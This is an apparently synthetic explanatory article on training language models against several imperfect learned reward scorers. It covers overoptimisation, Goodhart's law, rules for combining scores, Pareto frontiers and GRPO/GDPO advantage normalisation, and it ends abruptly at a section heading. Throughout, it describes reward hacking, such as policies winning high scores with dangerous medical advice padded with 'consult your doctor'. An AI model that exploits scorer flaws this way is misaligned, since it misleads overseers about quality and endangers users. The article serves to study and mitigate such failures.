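# Optimising against several imperfect learned scores: trade-offs, combined errors and joint satisfiability

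## What it means to train against several learned scores

Training against several learned scores means grading an AI model's outputs with two or more other models and adjusting the first model to improve its grades. Developers use learned scores because nobody can write a formula for what makes a reply helpful or safe. A *scorer* is any learned function that gives an output a number or a pass/fail verdict. The *policy* is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over outputs for each input. Each scorer only approximates what its designers want, so the policy trains on several approximations at once.

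An assistant that answers medical questions might be trained against four learned scores, for correctness, completeness, brevity and caution. Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with tablets for high blood pressure. A good answer explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, with some common tablets, strain the kidneys. It names those tablets, suggests asking a pharmacist about another painkiller, and adds nothing else. Even in this simple case, completeness and brevity conflict, because mentioning another drug interaction makes the answer more complete but longer.

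In this example, the scorers have some ordinary flaws. The correctness scorer gives slightly higher scores to confident prose. The completeness scorer gives credit for mentioning a topic, even if the answer says nothing useful about it. The caution scorer gives a high mark to almost any text containing "consult your doctor". The brevity scorer was trained on judgments from readers who found long answers tiresome, and its training data contained no answer under twenty words. These flaws do little harm while the assistant writes ordinary answers, but they start to cause trouble when training searches for whatever scores highest.

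The example is invented, but there are similar real cases. OpenAI's HealthBench is a set of health questions with grading criteria from experts. Each criterion falls under accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality or instruction following (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained models on 4,000 of HealthBench's 5,000 questions, using a larger language model as the grader.

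### From judgements to a score

The older way to make a scorer is to learn it from comparisons. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's family of open chat models, annotators wrote a prompt, read two answers and picked the better one. Meta then took a copy of the chat model, replaced the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number r, and trained it to minimise

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

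where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of one point amounts to a prediction that people will prefer the higher answer 73% of the time; two points, 88%. A scorer of this kind is a *reward model*. Only gaps enter the formula, so adding ten to every score would change nothing, and a point from one reward model has no fixed worth in points from another.

These models are useful but far from exact. On Meta's own safety comparisons, its safety model agreed with annotators 94% of the time when they called one answer significantly better, but only 55% of the time when they saw hardly any difference. The average was 64.5%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

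The newer way is to prompt a language model to act as judge. In *GRPO for Financial Advice Generation* (2026), for instance, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 marks each piece of business advice against a *rubric*, a list of eleven yes-or-no criteria. Using prompted judges avoids the need to collect comparisons, but their scores are noisy too. *Thomson* (2026), a report on training models for expert work, warns that a judge may score the same answer differently on different tries, so part of the spread in scores between answers is grading noise.

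### From a score to a policy

A developer can use a scorer without training the policy. In *best-of-N* selection, the policy generates N answers, the scorer grades them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. Meta also fine-tuned its model on the answers selected this way.

*Reinforcement learning* changes the policy step by step. At each step, the policy writes a batch of answers, the scorer grades them, and an update makes the better answers more probable and the worse ones less probable. The size and direction of the update depend on the *advantage*, which is how much better an answer scored than the answers it is compared with. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, takes an answer's score, subtracts the average of its group and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four answers to the ibuprofen question score 2, 1, 1 and 0, their advantages are +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The updated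 policy then writes the next batch.

Over many rounds of training, the policy can move far from where it began, so developers usually subtract a *KL penalty* from the score. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another. Here it is the average, over outputs the new policy writes, of the logarithm of each output's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the starting policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Training then maximises the score minus β times the KL. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point, but the penalty doesn't determine which direction it moves in. A perfect optimiser would multiply each answer's starting probability by exp(score/β) and rescale. With β = 0.5, one extra point of score therefore multiplies an answer's odds against another answer by about seven, even if the extra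 point is a scoring error.

Best-of-N also shifts the output distribution, by a KL divergence of at most log N − (N − 1)/N nats. This bound is about 6 nats for choosing the best of 1,000 answers and only about 10 for the best of 60,000.

### One scorer, pushed too far

By 2022 practitioners had often seen a score rise while the answers got worse, but nobody had measured the effect carefully, because doing so takes an enormous number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They treated its scores as the truth and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs, and then optimised a policy against each one. The policy is trained to raise the small model's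 score, called the *proxy score*, while the large model's score, called the *gold score*, stands in for true quality and isn't used to train the policy.

The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first, peaked and then fell. *Overoptimisation* is training past that peak, where a higher proxy score no longer means higher true quality.

Two formulas fit the gold score well. Writing d for the square root of the KL,

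- best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants (this β is unrelated to the penalty). Roughly, α measures how much each step gains early on, and β how soon the gains turn into losses. The best-of-N curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero, the untouched policy's level, at twice that distance, where the KL is four times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula when they had data only up to N = 1,000. It still held when they extended N to 60,000, which is better evidence than a good fit to data they already had.

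One test question in the experiment was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, "a sponge" had the highest proxy score. Among a hundred, the top answer was a tornado, with a proxy score almost four times as high and a gold score below zero. Among 30,000, it was a pothole, which the gold model rated above the sponge. Single questions are noisy, but the pothole's rating is a reminder that the "truth" in this experiment was another reward model. The curves don't measure how that model's judgement differs from what people want.

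Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. A policy five times larger peaked at nearly the same KL, although Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes. The KL penalty acted like early stopping. It changed where a run ended up but did not improve the gold score at a given KL. They cautioned that this result might depend on their settings.

The pattern has held up since. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more data helps. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained proxies on anywhere from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best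 gold score anyone could reach grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Across that whole 500-fold range, the square root grows by about 40%. (For their smallest proxy, plain log M fitted almost as well, so the exact shape is less certain than the slowness.) They also proved, in a simplified model, that the gain cannot exceed

s√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where s is the spread of true quality, K the KL budget and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Past a certain point, then, more KL buys nothing without more data, and the data have to multiply for the useful budget to inch up.

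### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it, two of which are the most relevant here.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise in the proxy. Selecting for a high proxy score selects partly for quality and partly for lucky error, so the winners are on average worse than their scores indicate. In the example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), a coach who drafts basketball players by height alone gets a better team than average, but it still disappoints anyone who expected the general trend linking height and ability to hold in full.

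*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when outputs with extreme scores are so unlike the scorer's training examples that the relationship between score and quality no longer holds. For example, a brevity scorer trained only on answers of at least twenty words may give its highest score to a four-word answer.

The distinction helps to explain the falling gold score. Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed. Then a fixed share of each extra proxy point is a real gain in quality. That share is the variance of quality divided by the sum of the two variances, so it is half when the variances are equal. The gold score would therefore keep rising as the proxy score rose. Since it fell, either the errors were not normally distributed or something besides noise contributed. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart.

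One remedy is to update the reward model as the policy changes. Meta collected comparisons in weekly batches, using its latest models, because a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly on outputs of a new kind. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd log k to the final gold score but leaves the regressional loss unchanged. Each doubling of the number of rounds therefore adds the same amount.

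### Why use more than one scorer

Meta trained Llama 2 against two learned scores, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Detailed instructions for making a bomb could count as helpful but are plainly unsafe, so a single reward model would have had to learn two partly conflicting standards. Annotators also needed different guidelines for judging helpfulness and safety. Each model did best on the comparisons it was meant for. On the helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model agreed with annotators 63% of the time and the safety model 56%. During training, Meta used the safety score instead of the helpfulness score when a prompt carried a safety tag or when the safety score fell below 0.15. At that threshold the safety model caught 55% of the unsafe answers in Meta's test set, so an optimiser could still find many unsafe answers that the model misses.

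OpenAI does something similar with GPT-5, as *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes: each reply to a safety-related prompt is scored from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety, and the two scores are multiplied. The case for several scores is at least as strong in medicine. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that good health answers have many dimensions and depend on context, which a single reward has trouble capturing. There is some direct evidence that the extra signals help. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), combining rubric grades, an overall grade and automatic code checks produced better instruction-following through most of training than either kind of grade alone.

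Training against "several scorers" can mean combining general-purpose scorers or combining scores for different qualities, and people often confuse the two. *PoEM* (2026), a paper on predicting the results of reinforcement learning, includes both. Some of its training targets average two, three or four general-purpose reward models. Others mix a helpfulness score with a safety score, in proportions of 50/50, 75/25 or 25/75. Mathematically, all of these targets are weighted sums.

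In the medical assistant example, if two correctness scorers give the same answer 0.9 and 0.3, their disagreement shows that at least one is wrong, and their average of 0.6 is an estimate of the answer's correctness. If the correctness scorer gives 0.9 and the brevity scorer gives 0.3, both may be right, because an answer can be correct and long. The average is still 0.6, but it now reflects a decision about how much length a correct fact is worth, rather than an estimate of any quality. No amount of data about the scorers' accuracy could show that this decision was mistaken. Adding scorers for the same quality can cancel errors if they don't all make the same ones, but each scorer for a new quality adds another demand on the answer, along with its own errors.

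Even when every score is accurate, training against several of them requires a way to trade one off against another. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 200 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). On a remainder problem, a version trained only on correctness answered correctly in 205 tokens, while the version trained on the sum of the two rewards answered incorrectly in 8. Both rewards measured what they were supposed to measure. The error came from the *combination rule*, the formula that turns several scores into one training signal, and from the fact that a short answer is much easier to produce than a correct one.

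The assistant's four scorers make mistakes, which raises the separate question of whether their errors cancel, add up or point in the same direction when training selects answers that score well on all four. Some questions may also have no answer that is correct, complete, brief and cautious enough at once. A developer can probably find out by trying whether any answer meets four requirements, but it is much less clear that any answer would meet forty.

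## Rules for combining scores, and the trade-offs each one makes

Different combination rules can prefer different answers, even when they work from the same scores. Suppose the medical assistant writes five answers to the ibuprofen question, and the four scorers grade each from 0 to 1 (the numbers are invented):

| Answer | Correctness | Completeness | Brevity | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breezy | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
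| Lecture | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Solid | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Even | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Terse | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.60 |

Breezy tells the user that the combination is safe, mentions kidneys and blood pressure in passing, and ends with "consult your doctor". This advice is dangerous, but it has three excellent scores. Lecture is entirely correct but two pages long. Solid is a good answer with some padding, Even is mediocre throughout, and Terse gets the main point right but omits several of the tablets.

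Six common rules, applied with equal weights where they need weights, pick all five answers between them:

| Rule | How it ranks answers | Pick |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Σ wᵢsᵢ | Breezy (0.750, Solid 0.738) |
| Minimum | minᵢ sᵢ | Even (0.65) |
| Weighted geometric mean | Π sᵢ^wᵢ | Solid (0.72) |
| Log-sigmoid sum | Σ log σ(rᵢ − rᵢ,ref) | Solid |
| Strict priority | by correctness; later scores only break ties | Lecture |
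| Gate | correctness must reach 0.70; then by the average of the rest | Terse |

Here sᵢ is the score on quality i and wᵢ is its weight. The weights add up to 1. The log-sigmoid rule works on the raw outputs rᵢ of reward models.

### The weighted sum

The weights in a weighted sum set exchange rates between the scores. One point of brevity makes up for a loss of w(brevity)/w(correctness) points of correctness, however high or low the two scores are. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a mine that produces several minerals, where each weight is a price per kilo. A weighted sum suits the mine because a kilo of copper sells for the same price whether or not the mine also produced any zinc.

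Medical advice is different. Moving from Solid to Breezy loses 0.85 points of correctness but gains 0.20 of completeness, 0.50 of brevity and 0.20 of caution. The gains total 0.90, so Breezy wins at equal weights because its brevity and stock phrases make up for its almost total failure on correctness.

Giving correctness more weight solves the problem for this question. If the other three scores split the remaining weight equally, Solid wins when correctness has a weight from about 0.27 to 0.38. Above that range, Lecture wins because its small lead in correctness outweighs its length. The range will differ for other questions, but the same weights usually have to be used for all of them.

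Developers often find weights by trial and error. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) object to this for several reasons. Developers see only the policies produced by the weights they try. Doubling the weight on an objective does not double the result for that objective. Engineers also end up settling trade-offs that someone else should decide, such as a government's choice between irrigation and flood risk. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues cite two studies of controlling a wet clutch, which has to engage both quickly and smoothly. The first used one hand-made reward and got acceptable results. The second compared several ways of combining the two aims and found better controllers.

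Scores are still usually combined with a weighted sum, including for safety. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored answers on ten safety rules. They found that the more evenly a rule's ratings spread over the scale (the higher their entropy), the worse the rule predicted which answer people preferred. On one dataset the correlation was −0.96. They therefore made each weight proportional to exp(−H/2), where H is the entropy, so an extra nat of entropy cuts a rule's weight by about 39%. The combined score beat equal weights on the safety part of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. This is a sensible way to weight evidence about one overall judgement, but the weights reflect how reliable each scorer is rather than how much each quality matters. A privacy rule with noisy ratings would lose influence even though privacy matters as much as before.

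Whatever weights the developer settles on, normalising the scores during training can change the exchange rates again.

### The minimum and the geometric mean

The minimum rule ranks an answer by its worst score, so no amount of brevity can make up for a correctness of 0.05. It suits someone who fears that any one of the scores might expose a disaster. *Mitigating Reward Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning*, a Manifund funding proposal by Peter Vamplew and two colleagues, suggests having several people independently write a reward for the same task and training the policy to maximise the lowest of these rewards, in the hope that the people will make different mistakes. The proposal has no results yet and includes a plan to compare the minimum with the mean and the median.

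The drawback is that only the worst score counts. The rule ranks Even above Solid, giving up 0.20 of correctness for 0.15 of brevity. An answer with scores of 0.65, 1, 1 and 1 would tie with one that scored 0.65 on everything. The rule also works only if 0.65 means the same thing on every scale. Reward models have no common zero or unit, so the "worst" score may come from whichever scorer gives low numbers. The proposal also lists differences of scale as a problem to solve.

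The weighted geometric mean is a compromise between the sum and the minimum. Its logarithm is Σ wᵢ log sᵢ, so it depends on proportional changes in the scores. With equal weights, doubling one score makes up for halving another, and a gain of 0.01 counts about twenty times as much at 0.05 as at 1. A score of zero makes the mean zero, whatever the other scores are. The product of two scores, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, ranks answers in the same order as their unweighted geometric mean.

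This rule needs scores that are never negative and have a meaningful zero, which rules out raw reward-model outputs. It is also very sensitive to small changes in low scores. An increase from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as much as an increase from 0.5 to 1, although the smaller increase may be only grading noise.

### The log-sigmoid rule, a soft "and"

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, started from a goal and worked out which rule would serve it. They wanted a policy that writes what the starting policy would write, but filtered for good answers. By Bayes' rule, such a policy gives an answer y a probability proportional to

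π₀(y) · p(good | y),

where π₀ is the starting policy. Perfect training on a reward u, with a KL penalty of strength β, multiplies π₀(y) by exp(u(y)/β) and rescales. With β = 1, the result is the filtered policy if u(y) = log p(good | y). Other values of β make the filter stricter or looser.

A reward model trained on comparisons can't supply p(good | y) directly, because only gaps between its scores mean anything. Wang and colleagues therefore call an answer good if people would prefer it to some reference answer for the same prompt. The reward model puts the probability of that at σ(r − r_ref), which gives

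u = log σ(r − r_ref).

With several qualities, the goal is an answer that is good on all of them. Suppose that, for a given prompt and answer, the judgement on each quality is independent of the others. Then the probabilities multiply, their logarithms add, and

u = Σ log σ(rᵢ − rᵢ,ref).

This is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good on every count, so the rule is a soft version of the logical AND. If we treat each score in the table as the probability of passing that test, Solid has a 27% chance of passing all four and Breezy has about 5%. The rule then always ranks answers in the same order as the equally weighted geometric mean.

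Suppose one answer beats the reference with probability 0.9 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99. The sum of raw rewards treats them as equal, because the odds multiply to 81 in both cases. Summing the log-sigmoid-transformed rewards instead, at β = 1, favours the balanced answer by a factor of 0.81/0.4455, or about 1.8. Now suppose there is only one quality, and two answers beat the reference with probabilities 0.99 and 0.999. Training on raw rewards favours the slightly better answer by a factor of about ten, although a reward model can hardly distinguish the two. With the transformation, the factor is about 1.01. In general, once an answer beats the reference with probability p, a small further gain in r adds only 1 − p times as much to u, so the incentive to push a score higher shrinks as p approaches 1.

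The formula's weak point is its assumption that the qualities are independent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that separate reward models can't capture how the qualities interact. With two qualities, each with a 0.9 chance of passing, the formula gives 0.81 and the true chance of passing both lies between 0.8 and 0.9, so the error is at most 0.09. With ten such qualities, the formula gives 0.35, but the true chance of passing all of them could be anywhere from 0 to 0.9.

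The rule has no weights, but the reference levels have a similar effect. A low reference for one quality is easy to beat, so the reward for that quality flattens early and training concentrates on the others. When training for a single quality, Wang and colleagues set the helpfulness reference at the 85th percentile of scores for the starting policy's responses to each prompt, and based the harmlessness reference on variations of "I can't answer that".

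The models in their experiment were very small by today's standards. They trained one reward model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, each with 220 million parameters, on conversations published by Anthropic, and optimised a small version of Google's PaLM 2 against both. They compared their method with a weighted sum of the raw rewards, using the best of nine weightings. An answer counted as a win if a larger reward model, not used in training, rated it above the starting policy's median on both qualities.

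The log-sigmoid rule won more often than the weighted sum, both in best-of-N selection with up to 191 answers and in reinforcement learning. At low KL, where the policy could do little to exploit errors, the advantage probably came from the rule's AND, which favours answers that score well on every quality. At high KL the weighted sum's win rate fell, and the gap became much larger. In separate runs on a single quality, policies trained on raw rewards also came to format answers as lists and tell users to consult a professional, and the transformation reduced both behaviours. These results are good evidence that the rule works as intended, but a win was also defined as an AND, and the judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models.

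### Strict priorities and gates

A strict priority order, also called a *lexicographic* order, compares answers on the most important score and uses the next one only to break a tie. It never gives up any of the top score for gains in the others. Learned scores almost never tie exactly, so the lower scores hardly affect the choice, and any error in the top score affects it directly. Lecture beats Solid because it leads by 0.08 in correctness, even though that lead may be within the grader's error and Lecture scores only 0.05 for brevity.

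Researchers have built training methods for such orders. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that theirs converge to policies that respect the order, and used them to impose safety constraints. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, study a more forgiving version with thresholds. They describe the few earlier methods as heuristics without guarantees, because the Bellman equation doesn't apply to them. (That equation, the basis of much reinforcement learning, values a step as its immediate reward plus the value of what follows.)

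A weighted sum can imitate a priority order if the lower-priority scores have a small enough range after weighting. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), on training models to search for information, adds a bonus for finding useful documents to a score for the final answer. Both lie between 0 and 1, and the bonus has a weight of 0.25, so a fully correct answer always outranks a fully wrong one. Partly correct answers can still be ranked out of order, since an answer scoring 0.6 with the full bonus beats one scoring 0.8 with none. Priority is strict if the top-priority score moves in fixed steps and the weighted bonus is always smaller than one step, but no positive weight is small enough if that score can take any value.

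A gate makes one score count only after another has passed a threshold. Llama 2 used one, switching from the helpfulness score to the safety score whenever the safety score fell below 0.15. In the example, correctness must reach 0.70, and after that the other three scores decide. Terse wins with a correctness score of exactly 0.70. Winners typically score close to the threshold, because correctness above it brings no further benefit. An answer at 0.69 would lose to Terse however good it was otherwise, and a small grading error near the threshold can let a bad answer through. If the gate gives every failing answer zero and a whole batch fails, training gets no signal about which answer came closest. Ranking the failures by the score they failed on avoids this.

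### The Pareto frontier and its dents

One answer *Pareto-dominates* another if it does at least as well on every score and better on at least one. The *Pareto frontier* consists of the achievable results that nothing dominates. All five answers in the table are on the frontier of this small set, so dominance alone can't choose between them.

With two scores, each answer can be plotted as a point on a chart. Maximising a weighted sum selects the first point touched by a straight line moving in from the top right corner, with its angle set by the weights. The line can reach any part of the frontier that bulges outwards. Where the frontier curves inwards, the line first touches a point on one side of the dent or the other, so no choice of weights selects an answer inside it.

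Suppose the mine's owner can get 3 tonnes of one mineral, 3 of another, or 1 of each. The owner may well want some of both to keep two customers happy. But with weights w and 1 − w, the options are worth 3w, 3(1 − w) and 1, and one of the first two is always worth at least 1.5. So no weighted sum picks the mixed option, although neither of the others dominates it. For the same reason, no positive weights would select Even in the medical example.

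The frontier of a small set of candidates often has dents, even when the frontier of all possible candidates has none. For points scattered at random with two scores, *Multi-criteria Anomaly Detection using Pareto Depth Analysis* (2011) proves that weighted sums can reach only between a half and five sixths of the frontier, on average and for large samples. In simulations the share was about 0.7. A follow-up, *Multi-criteria Similarity-based Anomaly Detection using Pareto Depth Analysis* (2015), extends this to d scores, where the unreachable share is at least (d − 1)/(4d − 2), or 17% for two scores and 23% for eight.

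Other rules can select points in the dents. The Chebyshev rule ranks a result by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point, plus a tiny multiple of the sum of all the weighted shortfalls. With equal weights and an ideal of 1 on every score, it is the minimum rule with a tie-breaker. Every point on the frontier wins under some setting of the weights. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation and proves that the resulting policy is still on the frontier when all the weights are positive.

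### Averages and single answers

The dents matter less for a policy that can randomise. If the assistant writes Solid six times in ten and Terse four times in ten, its average scores are 0.82, 0.67, 0.68 and 0.72, all higher than Even's. Any two policies can be mixed in any proportion, so the average scores that randomised policies can reach form a convex set, which has no dents. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) describes this set for finite decision problems as a polytope, a solid with flat faces, with the frontier on its surface.

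Roijers and colleagues conclude that the full Pareto frontier is necessary only when policies must be deterministic and the combination rule may be non-linear. Otherwise it is enough to find the policies that are best for some weighted sum, and to mix them where necessary. Mixing can be essential under rules that reward fairness between objectives, where *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that randomised policies can achieve outcomes that no deterministic policy can.

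Language models choose their words at random, so the convex set correctly describes their average scores. The lowest average score for the mixture of Solid and Terse is 0.67, which is higher than Even's 0.65. But a user who asks about ibuprofen gets only one reply, and the lowest score within a single reply is 0.50 for Solid and 0.55 for Terse. The mixture averages 0.52 on this measure, well below Even's 0.65.

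Hayes and colleagues distinguish the two calculations. *Scalarised expected returns* apply the combination rule to the average scores, while *expected scalarised returns* apply it to each outcome and then average the results. A commuter with a relaxed employer can make up for a late day with an early one, so only the averages matter. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey counts separately. The two calculations always agree for a weighted sum, but can recommend different policies for any other rule. Medical treatment usually calls for expected scalarised returns, and both surveys add that patients may object to having a coin toss decide their treatment.

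The objection that weighted sums miss parts of the frontier therefore matters most when a system must deliver one output, as in best-of-N selection, or when every output must be acceptable on its own. It matters much less for a policy's average scores.

### Dominance with many scores

Discarding every answer that another answer Pareto-dominates may avoid the need to choose a rule, but it discards very little when there are many scores, because one answer has to at least match another on every score to dominate it.

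For n random candidates with d independent scores, the expected number that nothing dominates is easy to calculate. Sort the candidates by one score, best first. Only the k − 1 candidates above it can dominate the one in place k, and they do so only if one of them also beats it on all the remaining d − 1 scores. By symmetry, the candidate in place k survives with probability E(k, d − 1)/k, where E(k, d − 1) is the expected number of survivors among k candidates with d − 1 scores. Hence

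E(n, d) = Σ E(k, d − 1)/k, summed over k from 1 to n, with E(k, 1) = 1.

| Number of scores | Undominated among 100 | Undominated among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 27.9 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 82.5 | 537 |

The usual approximation for large n, (ln n)^(d−1)/(d − 1)!, is badly misleading at these sizes. It gives about 9 for 100 candidates and eight scores.

Real scores are rarely independent. They leave fewer undominated answers when they rise and fall together, and more when they conflict. The share of undominated answers also grows with the number of scores in benchmark problems. *Balancing Pareto Front exploration of Non-dominated Tournament Genetic Algorithm (B-NTGA)* (2024) reports that an earlier study of one family of them found under 5% of solutions undominated with two objectives, about half with seven and over 99% with twenty. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*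 (2021) explains that evolutionary search methods that select by dominance then lose most of their pressure to improve, while methods that use many different weightings keep theirs but need ever more weightings to cover the frontier. With eight scores, then, dominance leaves most of the choice to the combination rule.

### Whether one number is enough

Every rule so far produces a single number or ranking, and researchers disagree about whether a single number can be adequate. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Reward is enough* that maximising one reward in a rich environment could produce all the abilities associated with intelligence, from perception to language. They pointed to AlphaZero, which learned openings, tactics and endgames from a reward given only for winning. They argued that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and that a general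 solution would cover multi-objective learning as a special case.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that a single reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with one entry. They argued that weighted sums miss solutions where the frontier curves inward, and that no single number can represent a strict priority order. An agent that keeps its objectives separate can also adapt quickly when priorities change and explain which trade-off it made. They also objected on safety grounds to an example from Silver and colleagues, in which an agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles goes on to invent technologies and found a corporation. They thought this too close to the thought experiment in which a machine told to make paperclips consumes every available resource.

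The two papers partly address different questions. Silver and colleagues ask whether one reward could give rise to intelligence, which they distinguish in a footnote from the claim that rewards can express every goal. Most of the theoretical points in Vamplew and colleagues' reply concern the second claim. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent with one reward might develop several internal objectives, as evolution produced animals with hunger, thirst and pain, but they think it more practical to design the objectives directly.

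Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study rules that rank policies by their average total on each of several rewards. They prove that a single reward depending only on the current state and action can rank all policies in the same way only when the rule amounts to a weighted sum. No such reward can reproduce the rankings given by strict priority, the minimum, gates or counting how many thresholds a policy meets, except in trivial cases such as a threshold that every policy meets. The result resembles a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, which shows that, under certain conditions, a group's preferences must be a weighted sum of its members' preferences.

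The theorem depends on what it means for a reward to express a task. If the reward only has to make one chosen deterministic policy optimal, a suitable reward always exists. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly, because training seldom finds the best one. This requirement is reasonable, and it suits language models because they never reach the optimum either.

However, the theorem covers rules applied to a policy's averages, so it restricts language model training less than it might seem to. When a scorer grades a complete reply, the developer can calculate the minimum, the geometric mean or a gate from that reply's scores and use the result as an ordinary reward. All six rules in the table can rank single replies in this way, although strict priority can be expressed as a single number only if the scores have a limited number of levels. A single fixed reward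 can't, in general, express a requirement on averages, such as keeping unnecessary refusals below 5% of replies while maximising helpfulness. Developers usually handle such requirements with Lagrange multipliers, which are weights that the algorithm adjusts during training.

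## Why the weights that take effect differ from the weights that were set

When a developer gives correctness twice the weight of brevity, correctness often doesn't matter twice as much in training, because the training algorithm rescales the scores before it updates the policy, and the rescaling depends on how much each score varies. A score's *effective weight*, meaning its actual influence on the updates, can be several times larger or smaller than the weight the developer set, and it changes from prompt to prompt.

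### How GRPO turns scores into updates

GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, standardises each output's score against a group of outputs for the same prompt, between 4 and 16 in most of the experiments below. Its predecessor, PPO, instead trains a second network to predict how well an output will score and compares the real score with the prediction. If there are several scores, developers who use GRPO usually add them up first:

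Rⱼ = w₁r₁ⱼ + … + wₙrₙⱼ

Aⱼ = (Rⱼ − mean(R)) / std(R)

Here rₖⱼ is output j's score on quality k, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. Every token in an output gets that output's advantage Aⱼ, and a clipping rule limits how much a single update can change the model.

Dividing by the standard deviation discards information. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, NVIDIA, 2026) works through the smallest case, with two outputs and two pass/fail scores. Each output's total is 0, 1 or 2.

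| Totals of the two outputs | Add, then standardise (GRPO) | Standardise each score, then add |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| Equal | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The figures use the standard deviation that divides by n − 1; dividing by n would give ±1 instead of ±0.71. Under GRPO, an output that passes both tests while its rival fails both gets the same advantage as one that wins on only one test. With two outputs, the advantage depends only on the sign of the difference between their rewards, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) also points out.

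### Standardising each score separately

GDPO, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, standardises each score within the group, multiplies it by its weight and only then adds:

Aⱼ = Σₖ wₖ (rₖⱼ − mean(rₖ)) / std(rₖ)

A final step standardises these sums over the whole training batch, so updates don't grow as developers add scores. Without it, some runs failed to converge.

Liu and colleagues describe the benefit of GDPO as finer resolution, and count how many distinct sets of advantages each method can produce. One of their examples doesn't work. Suppose two of three outputs pass only the first test and the third passes only the second. All the totals are 1, so GRPO gives every output an advantage of zero. With equal weights, GDPO does the same, contrary to the paper's claim, because each output's two standardised scores are exact opposites and cancel.

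The change in exchange rates seems more important than the resolution. Under GRPO, a point of score k is worth wₖ, relative to the other scores. Under GDPO it is worth wₖ/std(rₖ), so a point is worth more on scores where the outputs hardly differ. The five answers to the ibuprofen question show what this does. Their standard deviations are 0.33 for correctness, 0.34 for brevity, 0.16 for completeness and 0.14 for caution. With four equal weights, GDPO therefore values a point of caution at 2.3 points of correctness. If the five answers make up the whole batch, the advantages are:

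| Answer | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Breezy | +1.25 | +1.29 |
| Solid | +0.79 | +0.16 |
| Lecture | +0.13 | +0.82 |
| Terse | −0.62 | −1.31 |
| Even | −1.55 | −0.96 |

Lecture overtakes Solid because it scores higher on completeness and caution, the two scores that GDPO magnifies most. Breezy, the dangerous answer, comes first under both methods because they still add up the scores.

### NVIDIA's experiments

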